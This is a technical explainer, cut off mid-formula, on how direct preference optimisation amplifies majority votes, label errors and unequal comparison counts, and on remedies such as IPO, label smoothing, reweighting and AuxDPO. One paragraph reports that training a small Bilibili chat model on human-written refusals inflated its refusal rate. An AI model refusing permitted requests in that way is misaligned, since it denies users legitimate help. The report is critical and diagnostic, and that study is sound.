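# Direct preference optimisation on unbalanced preference data: how it fails and what corrects it

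## How direct preference optimisation works and what makes its data unbalanced

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Researchers at Stanford University introduced DPO in 2023, and developers of openly documented models still use it, usually near the end of training.

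A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference training normally comes after SFT. Developers use it partly because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an expert answer. It also suits tasks such as creative writing, which have no single right answer to imitate.

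### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from comparisons, a training method needs some account of how people make them. Suppose that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

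Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2.2 points higher has a 90% chance. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, and DPO depends on this.

The older route from comparisons to a trained model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then let the language model write answers, score those answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores. Without any restraint this would push the language model into unfamiliar text, where the reward model's scores mean little. RLHF therefore adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model,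 which is usually a frozen copy of the model after SFT:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over possible responses, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty for that difference.

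RLHF works, but it takes a lot of computing resources and is hard to tune. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), RLHF keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO keeps two.

### Removing the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can pursue the same objective without a reward model. Their derivation starts from a known result. For any reward, the model that maximises the penalised objective is

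$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. It is optimal because, for each prompt, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, and that divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal.

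The difficulty is the rescaling constant $Z(x)$. It is a sum over every response that the model could possibly write, which makes it far too expensive to compute. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

Now subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This yields the DPO loss, with $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

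$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The implicit reward of a response, $\hat r(x,y)$, is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models give the response the same probability, and positive when training has made the response more probable. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Training with DPO thus amounts to a classification problem in which the model must learn to give each pair a positive margin.

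DPO did well in early tests on models with at most 6 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare model-written summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time, against 57% for RLHF at its best setting.

DPO does not fully match RLHF, because the DPO loss contains the model's probabilities only for responses that occur in some pair. RLHF applies its penalty to whatever the model writes during training, whereas DPO uses the reference model only on responses in the dataset. DPO therefore depends more on which responses the dataset contains, and this matters when the data are unbalanced. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports a toy example in which every RLHF solution also minimises the DPO loss, but so do other solutions that RLHF would rule out. It advises against DPO where the pairs cover few of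 the possible answers.

### What a single pair does

The gradient of the loss, which determines each training step, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The last bracket pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. Both pushes act on the same parameters, so the chosen response can still lose probability overall, which researchers call likelihood displacement. The factor $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair badly wrong and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.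 The β at the front scales the whole step.

The weight of a pair depends only on the model's current margin for it. At the start of training the model and the reference are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair on which all judges agreed therefore starts with the same weight as one on which they split almost evenly.

The weight falls slowly. Suppose β is 0.1, the value Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used in *Index SLM Technical Report* for a small chat model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. Suppose also that training doubles the probability of the chosen response relative to the reference and halves that of the rejected one. The implicit rewards are then 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.069, and −0.069. The margin is about 0.139, and the loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.626. The weight falls from 0.5 to 0.465, so the pair keeps 93% of its original weight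 and training continues to widen the margin.

The table extends the arithmetic to larger changes. The last column uses β = 0.5, the value *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) uses for a family of open Japanese models.

| Chosen response / rejected response, against the reference | Margin (β = 0.1) | Loss (β = 0.1) | Weight (β = 0.1) | Loss (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
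| Doubled / halved | 0.139 | 0.626 | 0.465 | 0.405 |
| × 100 / ÷ 100 | 0.921 | 0.335 | 0.285 | 0.010 |
| × 10,000 / ÷ 10,000 | 1.842 | 0.147 | 0.137 | 0.0001 |

A ten-thousandfold change is less extreme than it sounds because these are probabilities of whole responses. A response of 200 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) becomes ten thousand times more probable if each token becomes, on average, less than 5% more probable. Ordinary training can easily produce such shifts. The table also shows that with a smaller β, the model must move further from the reference to achieve the same loss, which is why a small β permits large changes. The loss doesn't reach zero at either setting, so a pair that always carries the same label keeps changing the model, if only slightly.

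### How developers build their pairs today

The 2023 experiments mostly used human judgements, including a public set of 170,000 dialogues from the AI company Anthropic. Recent model reports mostly describe machine judges. This evidence comes from openly documented models, and Liu and colleagues point out that many leading developers do not disclose their full process.

LLM-jp-4 was trained with SFT and then DPO, with no reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the team sampled four responses from the model after SFT and scored them with another language model, gpt-oss-120b. The best response was used as the chosen one and the worst as the rejected one. For general helpfulness, scored from 1 to 10, the team kept a prompt only if the best response scored above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst, which removed near-ties. It also dropped pairs in which one final answer was more than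 1.5 times as long as the other, to stop the model from learning to favour answers for their length.

Other teams generate pairs during training. *Ministral 3* (2026), on a family of small models from the French company Mistral AI, describes an online version of DPO. At each step the current model writes two answers, and a reward model estimates the probability that each is the better one. DPO does not itself need a reward model, but this version uses one to label the pairs. An answer that gets stuck in an endless loop automatically loses. According to the report, the online version aligned the models with human preferences significantly better than DPO on a fixed dataset. In *Apertus 1.5*, a Swiss project, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) apply DPO after reinforcement learning. They use online pairs for their 8-billion-parameter model and a mix of online and pre-collected pairs for their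 70-billion-parameter one.

A third approach is to make the rejected answer worse on purpose. *Olmo 3* (2025) took answers that the model could no longer learn much from by imitation and paired them with even worse ones, on the theory that the contrast within a pair matters more than the quality of either answer. This "delta learning" needs no judge if the chosen answers come from a reliably stronger model than the rejected ones, but it also builds a systematic difference into every pair.

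### Four kinds of unbalanced data

A preference dataset can lean in several ways, and the remedies differ, so it helps to keep them apart.

Uneven vote shares arise when several people judge the same comparison and most of them favour one side. If ten colleagues read two drafts of a notice and seven prefer the friendlier one, its vote share is 70%. A dataset may keep all ten judgements or only the winner, in which case a 7–3 split looks the same as a 10–0 split. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in another survey titled *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, warn that the usual assumption of uniform preferences often skews a model towards the majority and neglects minority views. The training of *Ministral 3* retains more of the information, because its loss weights each of the two answers by its estimated probability of being preferred. This preserves the reward model's uncertainty,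 which may not match the real division among people.

A one-sided attribute is a feature that appears much more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones, or the reverse. A model trained on such data may learn the attribute instead of what makes a response better. Delta learning can cause this problem. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tests a strict version, in which the larger of two models writes every chosen response and the smaller writes every rejected one. The larger model's verbal habits are then always on the chosen side, whether or not they improve the answers. This setup is close to real practice. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes pairs from a 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter one, for training with a method related to DPO.

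For unsafe requests, Li and colleagues at Bilibili first considered pairs with a human-written refusal as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. They report that this inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget earlier abilities. When they prompted the model to write the refusals itself, these side effects went away. The chosen response was a refusal in both versions, so the lean towards refusal cannot by itself explain the difference. They argue that the model assigned very low probability to the human-written refusals, and that training on them forced it towards an unfamiliar style. The harmful imbalance may therefore be in a different attribute from the one a developer thinks to check.

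Comparison counts are unequal when the data contain more pairs for some kinds of prompt, or for some pairings of responses, than for others. The DPO loss is an average over pairs, so a category with more pairs has more influence on the shared parameters. In the LLM-jp-4 data for the 8-billion-parameter model, 1,193 of the 154,561 pairs, or less than 1%, came from the dedicated safety source. A small share is not a fault in itself. The model scored 3.69 out of 5 on a Japanese safety test at medium reasoning effort, slightly above the 3.55 of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. But Liu and colleagues do not compare runs with different shares of safety pairs, so we cannot tell how the number of safety pairs affected the score.

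Finally, approvals and disapprovals may differ in number. A shop's comment box might hold forty complaints and five notes of thanks, because satisfied customers rarely write. These comments are unpaired feedback, since each concerns a single item rather than a comparison of two. Standard DPO cannot use them directly, but a related method, KTO, is designed for this kind of data. The imbalance can remain even when developers form pairs. In the preference data of *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), 95.6% of 2,243 prompts have exactly one accepted response, while more than 90% have at least two rejected ones. If a developer pairs one accepted response with each of three rejected ones, DPO trains on the accepted response three times and on each rejected response once.

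These imbalances often occur together. If a dataset has few safety pairs and the preferred response in each is a refusal, it has both unequal counts and a one-sided attribute. Adding more pairs of the same kind would correct the counts but strengthen the lean towards refusal.

All four describe the data. Some papers use the similar phrase "gradient imbalance" for an asymmetry in the loss itself, between the pull towards chosen responses and the push away from rejected ones. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), drawing on earlier studies, describes the push away from rejected responses as often the dominant part of DPO's gradient. This asymmetry can appear even when the votes, attributes and counts are balanced, so rebalancing the data may not remove it.

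## How a modest majority in the labels becomes a near-certainty in the model

Take one prompt with two responses, A and B, and suppose that a share $p$ of all judgements favours A. If the dataset keeps every judgement, A is the chosen response in a fraction $p$ of the copies of this pair, and B in the rest. Write $m$ for the implicit reward of A minus that of B. The average DPO loss on the comparison is then

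$$L(m) = -p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-m)$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(m) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = p$, which means $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Writing the implicit rewards out in full and dividing by β gives the odds of A against B in the trained model:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(A \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

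Training raises the odds of A over B in the votes to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the odds are unchanged, and at β = 0.1 they are raised to the tenth power. The table shows how often the trained model would choose A over B if the reference model gave both the same probability.

| Vote share for A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.99% |
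| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves this result for both RLHF and DPO. Its Proposition 3.1 gives the optimal model as $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$. The paper puts the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so only the two right-hand columns matter in practice.

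At DPO's optimum, $\sigma(m) = p$, so the implicit rewards predict exactly how often a new judge would pick A. The amplification happens when the objective turns these rewards into probabilities. B's reward is slightly lower than A's, and only the KL penalty, which is weak at a small β, keeps B's probability up.

The formula applies to a model that can set the probabilities of A and B without affecting any other answer, and that is trained until the loss stops falling. Short training may not reach the probabilities it predicts. A narrow majority also gives a weak training signal, because the slope of the loss at the start of training has size $p - 0.5$, which is one fifth as large for a 60% majority as for unanimous labels. But the change required is small per token. At β = 0.1, a 60% majority calls for the odds to change by a factor of 58, which for two 200-token responses takes a shift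 of only about 1% per token in each. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that stopping early reduces this kind of bias without removing it, because the target of the training is itself biased.

### Pairs on which every label agrees

When a dataset holds only one label for each pair, every recorded vote share is 100% and the vote odds are infinite. The loss becomes $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, which keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows, so no finite margin minimises it. β no longer restrains the optimum, because infinite odds raised to any positive power are still infinite. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) warns that DPO may then converge to a model that always gives the same answer. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024)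 adds that labels are usually one-sided in this way.

In practice, the margin stays limited because training ends and pairs share parameters. If the data contain many similar pairs with conflicting labels, a model that can't distinguish them in effect fits their combined votes, and the formula for mixed votes applies again.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) as an answer. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) presents DPO and IPO as two cases of one objective:

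$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $y$ comes from the model in training and $y'$ from a fixed source of competing responses. DPO corresponds to $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is infinite when every judge agrees, so no penalty can outweigh it. IPO sets $\Psi(q) = q$, which never exceeds 1. The loss that results is a squared distance from a fixed target:

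$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big], \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Since $\beta h$ is the DPO margin, IPO pushes every pair towards a margin of one half. When votes conflict, the loss is lowest at $h = (p - 0.5)/\beta$. At β = 0.1, a unanimous vote therefore multiplies the odds by at most 148. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback* also reports a small synthetic experiment, using a few possible actions instead of text, in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

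Label smoothing takes a different route and keeps the DPO loss, but treats every label as if it had a small chance ε of being wrong:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon \log\sigma(-m)$$

Here $m$ is the margin of the chosen response over the rejected one. When the labels are unanimous, the loss now has its minimum at a finite margin, $m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. The next table compares the three losses at β = 0.1, again with equal reference odds.

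| Vote share for A | DPO | Label smoothing (ε = 0.1) | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 88% | 83% | 62% |
| 60% | 98% | 96% | 73% |
| 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 95% |
| 100% | no finite optimum | over 99.99% | 99.3% |

Smoothing makes the optimum finite, but still extreme. With ε = 0.1, a unanimous vote still multiplies the odds by 9 to the tenth power, about 3.5 billion. Smoothing also requires choosing a single ε for every pair, so it weakens reliable labels as much as doubtful ones.

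IPO has larger drawbacks. Its probabilities no longer track the votes in any simple way, and at β = 1 a 60% majority yields a probability of only 52%. This milder effect is partly a matter of scale, because for close votes IPO at a given β behaves like DPO at four times that β. When each pair has one label, IPO also sets the same target margin for a trivial difference as for a glaring one, and it reduces any margin that exceeds the target. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that neither IPO nor DPO applies the KL penalty properly, because the preference data don't cover the same responses as the reference model.

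A target that varies from pair to pair would avoid some of this. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes fitting a separate reward model first, then training the language model to reproduce its scores. This brings back the reward model that DPO had removed, and the paper notes that a reliable one is hard to extract from noisy preferences. To guard against an unreliable reward model, an extension of the method maximises the worst-case improvement over a family of plausible reward models.

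IPO and smoothing did worse than plain DPO in recent tests with deliberately corrupted labels. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of labels at random in two datasets, one of Reddit summaries and the other of Anthropic's dialogues. They trained Llama-2-7B on each dataset with each method and used GPT-5.1 to compare the answers with those from plain DPO. IPO won 10–18% of comparisons and smoothing won 11–19%, and both lost more often than they won in every setting.

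*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) also found smoothing worse than plain DPO, even when smoothing was given the true error rate. This may be because smoothing moves the preference share further from the truth. If 80% of judges prefer A and 20% of labels flip at random, the recorded share falls to 68%, and smoothing with ε = 0.2 then lowers the effective share to 61%. However, these tests measured the quality of answers, not whether a model reproduces a division of opinion, so they don't count against IPO or smoothing for that purpose.

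### Collapse and minority opinions in trained models

Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. They tested for it by training Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B on Anthropic's dialogues. For each test prompt, they generated two responses and measured the KL divergence between the trained model's split of probability across the two and the split implied by the reward model. Standard RLHF left an average divergence of 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 1.16 for OPT-1.3B, where zero would be a perfect match. A variant that also rewards varied answers lowered these figures to 1.57 and 0.68.

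This evidence supports the formula only indirectly. The runs used reinforcement learning with a reward model, not DPO, although the two share the same theoretical optimum. More importantly, Xiao and colleagues trace the collapse to the reference model. Given two of its own responses, the reference model nearly always assigned almost all of the probability to one, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that response length is the cause, because each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one, so a long and a short answer can have very different probabilities.

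The reference model therefore rarely gives two whole responses equal odds. If it considers A a million times more probable than B, a 60% vote for B at β = 0.1 still leaves A about 17,000 times more probable. Even at β = 1, the trained model would not match the votes. The paper's runs at different settings do not isolate the effect of β, because they divide the reward by β in the target as well as in training. For a small β, the paper has only a calculation that a preference of more than 70% becomes more than 99% at β = 0.1, which agrees with the formula.

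Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, used DPO to train GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia-2.8B on group opinions. They had GPT-3.5 write dialogues expressing the different answers to survey questions on global issues, then built preference pairs from them. The chosen opinions followed the actual distribution of answers in the United States, Pakistan or South Africa, while the rejected opinions were random. The researchers tracked the margins separately for the most common and the least common opinions.

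The margins for majority opinions rose during training. Those for minority opinions stayed negative and kept falling, so training made the models increasingly favour the response that the minority had rejected. The gap between the models' distribution of opinions and the real one also widened.

A negative margin for a minority can be correct. If 20% of judges prefer B, the margin in favour of B that correctly predicts the votes is $\log(0.2/0.8)$, or about −1.4. The damage comes from dividing that number by a small β. Yao and colleagues' result therefore fits the theory, but it comes from small models and mostly constructed dialogues, so it doesn't establish how strong the effect is in a large assistant.

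Their remedy trains the model to produce first a marker for a belief, such as a degree of agreement, and then a response conditional on that belief. One part of the loss fits the beliefs to the survey distribution. Another applies DPO within each belief, so that preferences from people with opposite views no longer push the same margin in opposite directions. During training, this narrowed the gap that DPO had widened. But the method requires knowing which belief lies behind each preference, and ordinary preference data don't include that. Slocum and colleagues instead leave the data unchanged and control the variety of answers separately from how close the model stays to the reference model.

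### Errors that run mostly one way

So far every vote has counted as a real preference, but some are mistakes. *RE-PO* lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise and careless or hostile feedback among the causes. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put the share of noisy preferences at 20% to 40%.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Let $\eta$ be the share of judgements that would favour A if nobody made mistakes. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the chance that a true preference for A ends up recorded as B, and $\varepsilon_1$ the chance of the opposite error. Qu and colleagues write the recorded share as

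$$q = (1-\varepsilon_0)\,\eta + \varepsilon_1(1-\eta)$$

and DPO then heads for a margin of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ instead of $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. Suppose that 40% of judges truly prefer A. If 30% of labels flip in both directions, the recorded share is 46%. The lead of B shrinks but survives, and at β = 0.1 with equal reference odds the model answers A about 17% of the time. Now let the same 30% error rate apply only to people who prefer B. The recorded share for A becomes 58%, and the model answers A 96% of the time. With correct labels it would have done so less than 2% of the time. Small errors of this kind are enough when opinion is evenly divided: if one in ten votes for B ends up recorded as a vote for A, a tie becomes a 55% majority, and the model answers A 88% of the time.

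Reweighting can undo the shift in principle. If labels for A carry a weight $g^+$ and labels for B a weight $g^-$, the optimal margin becomes

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{g^+}{g^-}$$

In the example of one-way errors, counting each label for A as 0.48 of a label for B restores the correct optimum. This ratio depends on $\eta$, which is unknown, but Qu and colleagues show that a two-level procedure finds the right ratio under idealised conditions. The inner level trains the model on the weighted noisy data, and the outer level adjusts the weights until the model does well on labels known to be correct.

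Correct labels are expensive, so the practical method uses a consistency test instead. It translates each prompt into Chinese and back into English, then adjusts the weights so that the model ranks the two responses the same way for both versions. With 20% to 40% of labels flipped at random, this method won about 61% of comparisons with plain DPO on the summaries. On the dialogues it won 65% at 20% flips, 74% at 30% and 41% at 40%, still winning more often than it lost. At 40% flips on the dialogues, the weights barely differed between correct and flipped labels, averaging 0.52 and 0.50 respectively.

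All of these flips were random in direction. The consistency test seems poorly suited to errors that all go in one direction, because a model that has learned such an error would repeat it on the translated prompt and pass the test.

Luo and colleagues (October 2026) give each comparison a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 means full trust in the label, 0.5 makes the pair uninformative, and 0 reverses the label. A penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1, and the method lowers a weight only when the model being trained contradicts the label. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 comparisons with randomly flipped labels, then used a reward model to measure win rates against a model trained with DPO on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means equal quality.

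| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing, true error rate given | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO, true error rate given | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Reliability weights | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

rDPO corrects the loss for a single known error rate that is the same in both directions. The reliability weights did better, but they downweighted only 30% to 31% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. They reached 52.8% even when no labels had been deliberately flipped, so some of the gain may not come from correcting those flips.

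Luo and colleagues have only simulation results for errors that depend on a feature of the responses, and their method corrects these errors much less well than random ones. They measured the distance between the estimated and true preferences, relative to the size of the true ones. With random flips, their method reduced this error from 0.63 under DPO to 0.38, compared with 0.16 for a fit to correct labels. With feature-dependent flips, the error fell from 0.67 to 0.53, compared with 0.17 for correct labels, and the direction of the estimated preference hardly improved. Their theory explains this result, because the method's weights rely on an initial DPO fit whose direction is roughly right, and feature-dependent errors can change that direction. Another 2026 method, FA-DPO, predicts the chance of an error from features of the pair. It is better suited to one-way errors, but Luo and colleagues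 point out that it is reliable only if its model of the errors is correct.

### When amplifying the majority is right

Suppose a question has one correct answer and each judge finds it 60% of the time, independently of the others. A model that matched the votes would be right 60% of the time. One trained with DPO at β = 0.1 would approach 98% accuracy, for the same reason that a committee's majority vote is more reliable than any single member's. Slocum and colleagues concede that this is a limitation of their own alternative, which worked best at a setting between ordinary DPO and exact proportionality to the votes. Annotators of the Anthropic data disagree 37% of the time, much of that disagreement is probably random error, and giving the majority some extra weight removes that error.

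The argument holds only if annotators' errors are independent and annotators are right more often than not. It fails when most annotators share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, because DPO then amplifies that bias as strongly as it would a correct judgement. It also doesn't apply to matters of taste or politics, where the minority is not mistaken.

A single label per pair cannot separate these cases. Luo and colleagues prove that, even if the true margin $d$ is known, anyone who guesses from one label whether it has been reversed will be wrong with probability at least $1/(1 + e^{|d|})$, when both possibilities are equally likely beforehand. For a 60–40 question, that means an error rate of at least 40%, barely better than tossing a coin. Finding every reversed label among 20,000 would require true preferences of around 20,000 to one on every pair.

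Repeated judgements by the same people would help distinguish errors from real disagreement. A 60–40 split could arise because everyone prefers A but errs 40% of the time, or because 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. If the same people judged the pair again later, their two answers would agree 52% of the time in the first case and every time in the second. Annotator identities are useful too, because a real division of opinion should lead the same people to vote together on related questions, while careless errors should not.

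Neither check detects a mistake that people make consistently. To estimate $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_1$ separately with such mistakes included, a developer needs a random sample of pairs whose answers have been verified by some other means, such as expert review. The sample must resemble the full dataset. When Qu and colleagues gave a version of their method a small set of correct labels, it did better than the consistency test in some settings and worse in others, and they suggest the set may not have been representative.

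## When some comparisons far outnumber others

The formula for mixed votes assumes that a model can set the probabilities of two answers without affecting any others. Under that assumption, collecting ten times as many judgements on one pair, with the same split of votes, multiplies its part of the loss by ten but leaves the minimum at the same margin. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response, so raising the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of others too. There may be no setting of the parameters that fits every comparison, and training with DPO then produces a compromise.

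Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, proved that the comparison counts set the weights of this compromise. Let $n_{ab}$ be the number of comparisons between responses $a$ and $b$, and $p^*_{ab}$ the share of them that $a$ wins under the true rewards. Let $p^r_{ab}$ be the share that a reward function $r$ predicts, and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of implicit reward functions that the model can express. DPO then selects

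$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{a,b} n_{ab}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{ab} \,\|\, p^r_{ab}\big)$$

where the sum also runs over prompts. In words, DPO looks for the expressible reward function whose predicted votes come closest to the true ones, and each comparison counts as often as it occurs. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true rewards, the best fit has no error on any comparison and the counts drop out. Otherwise the result depends on them.

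More data or cleaner labels don't remove this dependence, because the proof already assumes that every vote share is exactly right and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

### A three-response example

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the problem with one prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the expected reward is 1.0. A negative θ favours response 2, the best one, while a positive θ favours response 1 and makes response 2 the least likely.

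At β = 1, which reproduces the published figures, the margin of response 1 over response 2 is 2θ. The margins of 1 over 3 and of 3 over 2 are both θ. Each comparison contributes to the slope of the loss its count, times the rate at which its margin changes with θ, times the gap between the predicted and the true vote share. At the minimum these contributions cancel:

$$2n_{12}\,[\sigma(2\theta) - 0.269] + n_{13}\,[\sigma(\theta) - 0.731] + n_{23}\,[\sigma(\theta) - 0.119] = 0$$

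The three constants are the true vote shares for 1 over 2, 1 over 3 and 3 over 2. Suppose the data contain 5 comparisons of responses 1 and 2, 5 of responses 2 and 3, and 50 of responses 1 and 3. The condition becomes $10\,\sigma(2\theta) + 55\,\sigma(\theta) = 39.84$, which gives θ ≈ 0.40. The model now gives responses 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, and the expected reward falls to 0.895.

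None of the labels is misleading. Response 1 does beat response 3 in 73% of comparisons, and the 50 comparisons reflect that rate. But the model can fit this preference only by raising θ, which also lowers the probability of the best response. With 10 comparisons of each kind, the condition reduces to $\sigma(2\theta) + \sigma(\theta) = 0.694$. DPO then converges to θ = −0.43, and the expected reward rises to about 1.17.

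At θ = 0, the condition implies that DPO moves the wrong way once comparisons of 1 and 3 outnumber each of the other two kinds by more than about 3.6 to 1, assuming those two are equally common. IPO changes direction at the same ratio because its loss has the same slope as DPO's at θ = 0, apart from a constant factor. IPO takes smaller steps, so it does less harm when the counts are unbalanced but also helps less when they are balanced.

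| Method | θ, counts 5/5/50 | Expected reward | θ, equal counts | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.40 | 0.895 | −0.43 | 1.17 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.969 | −0.10 | 1.03 |
| AuxDPO | −0.50 | 1.199 | −0.50 | 1.20 |

A smaller β makes the model's response probabilities more extreme, as it does with vote shares. The balance condition fixes the product βθ, so at β = 0.1 the unbalanced counts lead to θ = 4.0. The model then gives response 1 about 98% of the time, whereas with equal counts it would give response 2 about 99% of the time.

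RLHF with an accurate reward model can't fail in this way. The starting model, θ = 0, has no KL penalty and is always an available solution, so the solution RLHF chooses never has a lower expected reward. Covering every possible answer is not enough for DPO, which fails in this example even though the starting model gives each response a probability of one third and every pair appears in the data.

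A language model with billions of parameters can satisfy many more comparisons at once than this one-parameter model can, and we can't tell from the example how often real preference data force such a conflict.

### AuxDPO

AuxDPO, the remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, gives the fit some extra freedom. It attaches an adjustable number $\delta$ to every response in the data and adds it to the implicit reward, so the margin of a pair becomes

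$$\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \delta(x,y_w) - \delta(x,y_l)$$

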